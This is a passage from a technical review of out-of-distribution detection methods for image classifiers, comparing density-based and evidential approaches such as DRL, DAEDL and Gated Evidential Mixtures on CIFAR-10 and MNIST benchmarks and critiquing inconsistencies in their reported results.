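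On 100 ImageNet classes, HVCM's AUROC averaged 92.73 over four sets of unfamiliar images. The best competitor, an energy score, reached 89.67, and the Mahalanobis distance on an ordinary network reached 63.14. Part of this gap may come from self-distillation, which HVCM used and the competing networks did not. Without self-distillation, HVCM still averaged 99.38 on CIFAR-10, against 96.90 for the best competitor, but that comparison had no Mahalanobis baseline. Isolating the benefit of the learned centres would require fitting the same Gaussians to features trained without those centres.

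### Choosing the distribution in advance

Instead of looking for a density that fits the features, an engineer can choose the density first and train the features to fit it. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Shape In-distribution Feature Space for Out-of-distribution Detection*, call this Distributional Representation Learning (DRL). They scale every feature vector to length 1, so all the features lie on a sphere, and give each class a von Mises–Fisher distribution. This is what a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction becomes when restricted to the sphere. Its log density is:

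ln qₖ(z) = εₖ cos θₖ − ln C(εₖ)

Here θₖ is the angle between z and the central direction of the class, and εₖ is the concentration, which is larger for tighter classes. The constant C(εₖ) makes the density integrate to 1.

The normalizing constant matters when some classes are tighter than others. Suppose there are three features, a tight class with a concentration of 10 and a broad class with a concentration of 2. An input at right angles to both central directions has a cosine of 0 with each, so the classes would tie without the constant. With it, the density is 0.00007 under the tight class and 0.044 under the broad one, about 600 times higher. Earlier methods avoided computing the constant by giving every class the same concentration. DRL learns a separate concentration for each class and approximates the constant with the first term of a series, which is accurate enough for 256 features.

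The classification loss only requires features to match their own class better than the others, so the network can classify a feature vector correctly even when it is far from its class's direction. DRL therefore also maximises the average log density over the classes, weighted by the network's class probabilities. One step computes these probabilities, and the next holds them fixed while updating the network's parameters.

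This creates a small problem during training. If the network computed an image's probabilities only once per pass through the data, they would come from much older weights by the time the image appeared again. Each batch therefore repeats half of the images from the previous one, so their probabilities are only one step old. Detection was considerably worse without this overlap.

Features can have a high average density without following the chosen distribution. The average is highest when the features of every image in a class point exactly in the class's central direction, but a von Mises–Fisher distribution spreads them around it. An engineer who wants to interpret the density literally should compare the features' actual spread with the spread the distribution predicts.

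The table compares AUROC for DRL and three alternatives. SSD+ first trains the features contrastively, pulling images of the same class together and pushing others apart, then fits the Mahalanobis distance. PALM gives each class several central directions. The hard sets contain images that closely resemble the training data.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, hard sets |
|---|---|---|---|
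| Mahalanobis distance, ordinary training | 86.50 | 79.53 | not reported |
| SSD+ | 97.38 | 85.91 | 77.80 |
| PALM | 97.57 | 93.82 | 81.76 |
| DRL | 97.83 | 90.13 | 84.50 |

DRL did best on CIFAR-10 and on the hard sets, but was 3.7 points behind PALM on the standard CIFAR-100 tests. On CIFAR-10, it beat SSD+, which fits its density only after training, by less than half a point. Better feature training alone can therefore provide most of the improvement over an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. Including the density in the loss may explain some of DRL's larger lead over SSD+ on CIFAR-100, but the two methods also train their features differently.

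### Joint against separate training on images

The Sensorless Drive experiment favoured joint training, but published results on images mostly favour fitting the density after training. Yoon and Kim's DAEDL, which fits its Gaussians after training, used the same types of network as Posterior Networks. Both papers report AUPR with familiar images as the positive class and the total evidence as the score.

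| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Posterior Networks (joint) | DAEDL (separate) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Japanese characters | 94.59 | 99.92 |
| MNIST, pictures of clothing | 97.24 | 99.87 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 77.71 | 85.54 |

DAEDL also used spectral normalisation, but its CIFAR-10 result was still 85.04 without it. The table shows that a separately fitted density can beat a jointly trained one on similar architectures. It does not isolate the effect of when the density is fitted, because the two methods also differ in their losses, densities and number of features, and Charpentier and colleagues used only 60% of the data for training.

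Carlotti and colleagues argue more directly for separate training. By Bayes' rule, their density-informed pseudo-counts equal those of Posterior Networks when all the estimates are exact, but computing them requires only one density instead of one for each class.

The pseudo-count method separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 96.60, compared with 77.60 for Posterior Networks. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the scores were 90.02 and 76.91. Much of the gap may come from the networks. The pseudo-counts used 640 features from a wide residual network whose classifier was 95.03% accurate, while Posterior Networks kept their own, weaker backbone, with only six features and 81.69% accuracy.

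Carlotti and colleagues fitted a flow directly to the pixels of MNIST images. This density doesn't use the network's features, so changes to the network's weights don't make it out of date. It separated MNIST digits from Japanese characters with an AUROC of 99.97, compared with 96.02 for Posterior Networks. The approach is less reliable on photographs. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which a flow trained on raw pixels could not distinguish CIFAR-10 from SVHN.

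### When compact classes hurt detection

A loss that rewards high density also rewards squeezing each class into a smaller region of feature space. With six feature dimensions, halving a class's spread in every direction raises the density at its centre 64-fold. In Posterior Networks, the pseudo-count there rises by the same factor, even though the amount of training data hasn't changed. The entropy term in the loss only weakly discourages extreme pseudo-counts.

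Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested whether compact classes help detection. Ray trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with center loss, which penalises the squared distance between each feature vector and the centre of its class. Ray then fitted class means and a shared covariance to length-normalised features. A small network combined the Mahalanobis distance with the softmax entropy and the similarity to the class means. It was trained on familiar images, random noise and some SVHN images that were not in the test.

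The table gives AUROC for one pair of runs with the same random seed, then the mean and standard deviation of five runs with center loss.

| Unfamiliar images | Without center loss | With center loss | Five runs with center loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93.72 | 91.63 | 92.33 ± 1.34 |
| Half the classes of CIFAR-100 | 90.79 | 89.55 | 89.30 ± 0.39 |
| Random noise | 100.00 | 99.80 | 98.48 ± 2.13 |
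| Average | 94.83 | 93.66 | 93.37 ± 0.85 |

Ray concludes that center loss significantly harms detection, but the version without it was run only once. That run averaged 94.83, while the best of the five runs with center loss reached 94.48. If center loss made no difference, the single run would still score highest of the six one time in six. The CIFAR-100 result is more convincing because it is nearly four standard deviations above the mean of the five runs with center loss, but several runs without center loss are needed to confirm it.

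Differences of this size can easily mislead, as another of the single runs shows. Removing SVHN from the small network's training data raised AUROC on SVHN from 91.63 to 92.22, but the paper's text describes a fall to 89.14, which is the figure for CIFAR-100 in its table.

Ray suggests that tight clusters leave less room between classes for unfamiliar inputs to stand out. Shrinking the whole feature space evenly cannot make detection harder with a plain Mahalanobis distance, because refitting the Gaussians restores every distance. If only the familiar classes shrink, an input between them is more standard deviations from each mean and should be easier to detect. Compact classes would hurt detection only if training also drew unfamiliar inputs into the clusters or distorted the covariance. The covariance could be distorted here because the fit adds a fixed 0.00001 to every variance, which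 matters more when the variances are tiny. The experiment did not test either explanation.

Other results show that compactness can help. When Wu and colleagues removed the pull towards the class means, AUROC fell from 99.16 to 74.03. Their training also used a large set of outliers to push unfamiliar features away from the classes. Center loss and the losses of Posterior Networks, HVCM and DRL use only familiar data, so they include no such push. Constraints such as spectral normalisation may therefore still be useful in joint training.

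### Updating a jointly trained network

Joint training keeps the density close to the distribution of the features only while both are being trained. If an engineer later fine-tunes the encoder alone, the density goes out of date, as a separately fitted one would. In the earlier one-feature example, two classes had means of 0 and 6, and an update moved the second mean to 8. Suppose a Posterior Network had learned the two original Gaussians exactly from 1,000 images per class. The update moves a typical member of the second class from 6.5 to 8.5, and its total evidence falls from 354 to 20. An unfamiliar input moves from 3.8 to 5.8, and its total evidence rises from 38 to 393.

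Continuing to train with the joint loss keeps the densities matched to the features if the training set still contains images of every class. If it contains only new classes, there are no images to show how the old classes' features have moved, and their densities become outdated. The engineer then has to infer the drift from other images, as with stored Gaussians.

The mismatch is easy to repair in HVCM, which already computes its means and covariances from averages. Posterior Networks take more work because their flows have to be retrained on the new features. The flows, like the Gaussian output layer of Wu and colleagues, also determine the predicted class, so stale ones can cause misclassifications. In DAEDL, a stale density leaves the predicted class unchanged unless the density factor is 0. An accuracy test is therefore more likely to reveal the problem in a jointly trained network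 than in DAEDL, although it would miss the mismatch in this example, where both inputs keep the same class.

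## Replacing the fixed density with a learned gate

The engineer still chooses the form of a jointly trained density, such as a Gaussian or a flow, in advance. Mohammed and colleagues propose Gated Evidential Mixtures (GEM) as a remedy for DAEDL's fixed density. GEM uses small networks that learn how to adjust each prediction and are trained together with the classifier. Of its three versions, GEM-CORE has a gate and one classification head, and GEM-MIX has a gate and three heads. GEM-FI, the full method, adds a penalty based on Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a probability is to the numbers that produce it.

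### From features to gated probabilities

GEM-FI processes a CIFAR-10 image in six steps:

1. An 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) with spectral normalisation computes the features z.
2. A small network called the energy head turns z into a single number, the energy. A sigmoid function squeezes this into a signal s between 0 and 1.
3. Three classification heads each compute their own logits from z. The model clips the logits to between −10 and 10 and exponentiates them to get each head's Dirichlet parameters.
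4. A Gaussian mixture fitted to the training features gives a density score ρ, and the model multiplies every Dirichlet parameter by it.
5. Each head divides its parameters by their total to get class probabilities. A router, another small network, uses z and s to give each head a weight, and the model takes the weighted average.
6. The gate network uses z and s to produce one gate per class, between 0.1 and 0.9. The model multiplies each class probability by its gate and rescales the results to add up to 1.

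With gates g and averaged probabilities p, the final probability of class k is:

gₖpₖ / ∑ⱼ gⱼpⱼ

Suppose the heads give an image an 80% chance of being a cat and a 20% chance of being a dog, and the gates are 0.3 for cats and 0.6 for dogs. The products are 0.24 and 0.12, so the final probabilities are 67% and 33%.

The energy is meant to be higher where training data are sparse, but the architecture doesn't enforce this. The gate network also has to learn how a high energy should affect each class.

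### Losses and synthetic outliers

The main loss is −ln of the correct class's final probability. A weak penalty pulls each head's Dirichlet parameters towards 1.

Unlike DAEDL, GEM-FI also trains on unfamiliar inputs, although these are synthetic outliers that lie close to the known classes. It draws them as feature vectors from Gaussians fitted to the classes, as VOS does, and learns to give them low evidence. A further loss encourages low entropy on familiar inputs and high entropy on the outliers.

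The Fisher penalty applies to the router. For each head, it takes the gradient of the correct class's log probability with respect to the head's logits, and squares its length. The gradient is 1 − p for the correct class and −p for each of the others, so the squared length is:

(1 − p_correct)² + ∑ p_wrong²

This is the head's Brier score on that image. With two classes, it is 0.02 for a head that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and 1.62 for one that gives it 0.1. The penalty averages the heads' scores, weighted by the router, so it trains the router to give more weight to heads that already classify the image well.

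It does not reward using several heads. Mohammed and colleagues list among the method's failure modes head collapse, in which the router sends almost everything to one head. They rely on a separate entropy term to prevent it.

The same Fisher values also adjust the router's weights directly during training. At the strength used for CIFAR-10, 0.1, the adjustment changes the ratio between two heads' weights by at most 10.5%.

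### Results against DAEDL

The AUPR and AUROC figures below use the total evidence as the score.

| Measure | DAEDL | GEM-FI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 91.11% | 93.75% |
| Brier score, CIFAR-10 | 14.27 | 6.81 |
| AUPR, MNIST against Japanese characters | 99.92 | 99.96 |
| AUPR, MNIST against clothing | 99.87 | 99.99 |
| AUPR, CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 85.54 | 92.59 |
| AUPR, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 88.19 | 90.20 |
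| AUROC, CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 89.30 | 95.09 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 86.10 | 89.06 |

The MNIST tests are too easy to separate the methods. On CIFAR-10, GEM-FI leads on every measure, and its lead is larger on SVHN than on the near-OOD CIFAR-100. GEM-FI's extra parts make each pass through the training data 49% slower than DAEDL's, and prediction 20% slower.

DAEDL detects corrupted images better than GEM does. At the second level of corruption on CIFAR-10, even softmax confidence had a higher AUPR than GEM-FI (61.88 against 59.39), and GEM-CORE (58.09) scored slightly lower than the original evidential network (59.01). Mildly corrupted photographs remain close to the familiar ones, so one might expect a method that better handles inputs at the edge of the training data to do well on them, but Mohammed and colleagues did not optimise GEM for this task.

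### What the ablations isolate

Mohammed and colleagues added the components one after another on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show AUPR based on total evidence.

| Version | Accuracy | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidential network | 83.55 | 79.12 | 84.18 |
| With spectral normalisation | 91.00 | 85.20 | 86.50 |
| And the energy gate (GEM-CORE) | 93.34 | 87.80 | 84.00 |
| And three heads (GEM-MIX) | 93.27 | 90.60 | 84.46 |
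| And both Fisher terms | 93.60 | 75.01 | 72.03 |
| And an energy-based loss | 93.70 | 94.93 | 87.37 |
| And the uncertainty loss (GEM-FI) | 93.75 | 92.59 | 90.20 |
| GEM-FI without spectral normalisation | 92.10 | 78.64 | 72.44 |

The gate raised AUPR on SVHN by 2.6 points and lowered it on CIFAR-100 by 2.5. With the top class probability as the score, the gate raised AUPR on both, by 4.4 and 2.4 points. Spectral normalisation mattered more than the gate. Removing it from the full method lowered AUPR by 14 points on SVHN and 18 on CIFAR-100.

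The first row is not a clean baseline. All its figures match those Yoon and Kim list for an evidential network without their additions, and their CIFAR-10 experiments used VGG-16. If the later rows all come from ResNet-18, the improvement in the second row reflects both spectral normalisation and a change of architecture. In their conference slides, Mohammed and colleagues attribute it to spectral normalisation alone.

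The effect of the Fisher terms is also unclear. Adding both to GEM-MIX cut AUPR on SVHN from 90.60 to 75.01, and the adjustment to the router's weights alone cut it to 75.38. That is a surprisingly large drop for an adjustment that changes the ratio between heads by at most 10.5%. Mohammed and colleagues attribute the drop to the Fisher terms amplifying poor routing until the energy-based loss has produced a useful signal. But the table has no version with every component except the Fisher terms, so it doesn't show what they add to the full model.

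A separate test comes closer by varying the Fisher strength. Cutting it to a tenth of its usual value lowered the full method's AUPR on SVHN only from 92.59 to 91.43, and increasing it tenfold lowered AUPR to 90.80.

The slides list the components in a different order from the paper, so the drop in AUPR comes from a different component in each. In the slides, the energy-based and uncertainty losses bring AUPR to 94.9, and the Fisher terms then reduce it to 92.6. In the paper, the version that scored 94.93 already had the Fisher terms, and adding the uncertainty loss caused the drop.

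Synthetic outliers could have given GEM-FI an unfair advantage, so Mohammed and colleagues also tested GEM-FI without them and two competing methods with them. Re-EDL is a later evidential variant. The table shows AUPR on SVHN.

| Method | Without outliers | With outliers |
|---|---|---|
| DAEDL | 85.54 | 87.34 |
| Re-EDL | 89.89 | 90.67 |
| GEM-FI | 91.82 | 92.59 |

The synthetic outliers account for less than one point of GEM-FI's seven-point lead over DAEDL. GEM-FI without outliers still beats DAEDL with them by 4.5 points, but it beats Re-EDL with them by only 1.2 points, about the standard deviation between Re-EDL's runs (1.1). Plain noise in feature space worked less well than the outliers.

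### How far a gate can lower confidence

To lower confidence, the gate network has to give the leading class a smaller gate than its rivals. If the gates for all classes shrink by the same factor, the final rescaling cancels the change, so gates of 0.1 for every class give the same probabilities as gates of 0.9. The formula therefore doesn't match the summary in the slides by Mohammed and colleagues, where inputs far from the training data get a smaller gate and so a more cautious prediction.

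Even then, the largest gate the bounds allow is nine times the smallest, so gating changes the odds between two classes by a factor of at most 9. The table shows the range when all the other classes share one gate.

| Top probability before gating | Lowest after gating | Highest after gating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.9999 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.994 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.988 |
| 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.93 |

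The gate has little effect when a network is almost certain about an unfamiliar input, which is the case that matters most. With ten classes, it can make the probabilities uniform only if the highest was 50% or less. DAEDL can make them uniform however high the top probability was. With two classes, a density factor of 0.2 lowers a probability of 99.9% to 80%, and a factor of 0 lowers it to 50%.

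A gate can also change the predicted class, which DAEDL's positive density factor cannot do. In the last row of the table, the class that started at 60% can fall to 14%.

On familiar images, the main loss rewards confident predictions, and the quickest way to raise the correct class's final probability is to give it a large gate and the others small ones. The gate then acts as an extra classifier that can add as much as ln 9, or about 2.2, to the difference between two logits. This fits what Mohammed and colleagues remark, that gating makes GEM-CORE's predictions extremely sharp.

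Mohammed and colleagues prove that the gated probabilities change smoothly with the input, provided each part of the network does. This rules out sudden jumps, but smooth predictions can still be overconfident everywhere outside the training data.

Averaging the heads can lower confidence much further. If one head gives a class a probability of 0.999 and another gives it 0.05, their equally weighted average is 0.52. The three heads disagreed on 9% of CIFAR-10 test images, 31% of CIFAR-100 images and 47% of SVHN images. The router also spread its weights more evenly on unfamiliar inputs. The largest weight averaged 0.87 on easy familiar images and 0.42 on SVHN, compared with 0.33 for an even split.

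Measuring this disagreement directly gave the best AUPR on SVHN (93.06) but the lowest of the five scores on CIFAR-100 (89.60), as one would expect if the heads make the same mistakes on images that resemble the training data. More heads did not help. AUPR on CIFAR-100 fell from 90.20 to 87.63 with four heads and was 90.15 with five.

### The Gaussian mixture inside GEM-FI

GEM-FI only partly replaces the fitted density, because its density score ρ still comes from a Gaussian mixture. ρ multiplies all of a head's parameters equally, so it cancels when the head divides them by their total to get class probabilities. Halving ρ halves the evidence but leaves those probabilities unchanged.

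There is one exception, which occurs when ρ is very small. The code adds 0.00000001 to each parameter after multiplying by ρ, and when ρ is small enough, this constant dominates and each head's probabilities become uniform. The score ρ is the sigmoid of the log density, raised to a power γ. With γ = 1, a log density of −40 is low enough to cause this, even at the largest logit that the clipping allows. Log densities far below zero are common with hundreds of features, so the scaling of the density determines how often this happens.

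The gate has the opposite limitation, because it multiplies the probabilities after the model has combined the heads and does not change the Dirichlet parameters. The headline AUPR of 92.59 is based on the total evidence, which at test time comes from the heads' logits and the Gaussian mixture, so the gate can affect it only through training. The energy could also affect the total evidence through the router's weights, which it helps to set.

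Mohammed and colleagues argue that evidence falls as an input moves away from the training data, provided the exponentiated logits do not grow faster than the density decays. Clipping the logits ensures this by capping each parameter at about 22,000 before the density scales it. The decline in evidence therefore comes from the Gaussian mixture and would occur without a gate.

The mixture's measured contribution was modest. Setting ρ to 1 for every input lowered AUPR on SVHN from 92.59 to 91.00, about twice the loss from removing the synthetic outliers. GEM-FI therefore keeps most of its performance on that test without using the density at prediction time. But the synthetic outliers come from class Gaussians, so a version with ρ = 1 still depends on fitted Gaussians during training.

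The training loss gives another reason to doubt that total evidence measures familiarity. Multiplying all of a head's parameters by 100 leaves the main loss unchanged, so that loss does not determine how much evidence the heads give familiar images. The penalties and the outliers have to do that. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, question whether evidential networks learn meaningful uncertainty despite their strong results, and cite earlier work by Bengs and colleagues that found this uncertainty unreliable. A good detection score can still be useful, but it does not show that the evidence measures how much relevant data the network was trained on.

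A change to the backbone also affects more parts of GEM-FI than of DAEDL. The energy head, gate, router and classification heads all take the old features as input, and the Gaussian mixture models those features. Refitting the mixture would correct only ρ. But the extra learned parts are small, since GEM-FI has 11.38 million parameters and DAEDL has 11.17 million on the same backbone. An engineer who still has the training images could therefore keep the new backbone fixed and retrain the rest with little compute.

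### Problems with the comparison

The GEM-FI paper's DAEDL results for accuracy, Brier score and AUPR are identical to those Yoon and Kim published, including the standard deviations. Yoon and Kim used VGG-16 for those results, while GEM-FI uses ResNet-18. The stated positive class for AUPR also differs: familiar inputs in Yoon and Kim's paper and unfamiliar inputs in the GEM-FI paper. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026), a more recent evidential method, keeps Yoon and Kim's convention.

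The architecture alone could account for GEM-FI's 5.8-point lead over DAEDL. When Mukhoti and colleagues replaced VGG-16 with a wide residual network, both with spectral normalisation, the AUROC of their feature density on SVHN rose by 8.2 points.

Mohammed and colleagues must have built a ResNet-18 version of DAEDL, because their comparison of computational requirements includes one. They list 11.17 million parameters for DAEDL, well below the 14.9 million that *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) reports for VGG-16. Detection results from that version would settle much of the question.

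Some figures in the GEM-FI paper also conflict with one another:

- The original evidential network has a Brier score of 23.38 in one table and 27.34 in another. Yoon and Kim reported 33.38.
- One table averages AUROC over SVHN and CIFAR-100 and gives GEM-FI 89.30 and DAEDL 88.19. The separate AUROC figures average 92.08 and 87.70, so GEM-FI's lead is either 1.1 or 4.4 points.
- The main results give GEM-CORE an AUPR of 87.80 on SVHN using total evidence and 89.87 using the top probability. The discussion of the precision-recall curves gives it 93.87, which would put it ahead of the full method.

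These conflicts do not reverse the ranking of GEM-FI and DAEDL. They do make small differences between the versions of GEM hard to interpret.

### A Brier score that is too low

GEM-CORE's reported Brier score of 1.27 is far below DAEDL's 14.27, but it is lower than the stated formula allows. The formula sums the squared errors over the classes, and a misclassified image contributes at least 0.5 before the multiplication by 100. The error is smallest when the correct class gets just under 50% and the wrong one just over, which gives 0.25 + 0.25. GEM-CORE's accuracy is 93.34%, so it misclassifies 6.66% of the images and its score cannot be below 3.33.

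Mohammed and colleagues attribute the low score to nearly certain predictions. But a wrong prediction made with complete certainty contributes 2, so a classifier that was always certain would score 13.3 at this accuracy. According to the caption of another table that repeats the score, it is an average over the classes. Dividing 13.3 by the ten classes gives 1.33, close to the reported 1.27. On the stated scale, GEM-CORE's score would then be 12.7, only slightly better than DAEDL's.

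The same explanation cannot hold for GEM-FI, which has a score of 6.81 under the same caption. Multiplying by ten would give 68.1, far too high for a network with 93.75% accuracy and an average gap of 2.4 points between confidence and accuracy. Either the scores for GEM-CORE and GEM-FI are on different scales, or at least one of them is wrong.

Taken at face value, the Brier score of 6.81 is possible but strikingly low. A perfectly calibrated classifier cannot have a Brier score below its error rate, which is 6.25 here, and it gets close only if nearly every prediction is either certain or split evenly between a few classes.

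Calibration error is easier to compare. It was 7.22% for DAEDL, 2.42% for GEM-FI and 1.94% for GEM-CORE. An ordinary softmax network with temperature scaling had a lower error than all three, at 1.06%, but was worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

### Does the energy follow the training data?

Mohammed and colleagues tested the learned energy by comparing it with the distance from an image's features to their ten nearest neighbours among the training features. The rank correlation was 0.82 on MNIST and 0.74 on CIFAR-10. If the two measures were jointly Gaussian, a correlation of 0.74 would mean that they ranked about 77% of image pairs in the same order.

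They found that departures from the trend were concentrated near class boundaries and where regions with much training data meet regions with little. They say that when features drift, a fixed density misranks inputs near class boundaries, among others. The energy may still do better there than a stale density, but they did not test this.

They treat the energy as a control signal, not as an estimate of density, and do not guarantee that it rises with distance from the data. They suggest that a stronger guarantee might require modelling the support of the data explicitly, as a density does.

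Another problem is that s barely changes when the energy is large. The sigmoid of 10 is 0.99995 and the sigmoid of 20 is even closer to 1, so a moderately unfamiliar input and an extremely unfamiliar one get almost the same s. Clipping has the same effect on DAEDL's density factor. The gate and router also receive the features themselves and could still use those to separate such inputs.

### Other learned gates

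Other detectors also use gates, usually for a narrower purpose. *SABRE* (2026), which studies how to choose among detectors on a limited budget, includes a detector called GMAP. GMAP fits a mixture density to each class's image features and adds a second signal from a caption of the image. A learned gate sets the weight of the caption signal according to how reliable the text is for that image.

Both parts of GMAP's score can only rise as an input becomes more novel, so neither can reverse the ranking by itself. GEM-FI does not constrain its gate or energy in this way. GMAP also uses features from a frozen network, so its density does not go out of date.

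Ray tested whether a gate alone could detect unfamiliar inputs. A linear gate sends the features of a ResNet-18 to five small expert networks, and the uncertainty is 1 minus the largest gate weight. This assumes that the gate will spread its weight more evenly on unfamiliar inputs. But a linear layer followed by softmax usually concentrates its weight on one expert as the features move further from the training data, just as softmax confidence usually rises. A version of the Mahalanobis distance that combines several layers performed best in Ray's comparison.

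Explicit densities are also competitive with GEM-FI. The pseudo-counts of Carlotti and colleagues, which use Gaussians fitted after training, had a higher AUROC than GEM-FI on both SVHN (96.60 against 95.09) and CIFAR-100 (90.02 against 89.06), but a lower AUPR on CIFAR-100 (88.59 against 90.20). Carlotti and colleagues used a wide residual network, so the backbone may favour the fixed density here, as it may favour GEM-FI in the comparison with DAEDL.

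As of early December 2026, there appears to be no independent replication of GEM-FI and no published reply to it. Mohammed and colleagues limit their claims to small benchmarks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 and do not extend them to ImageNet.
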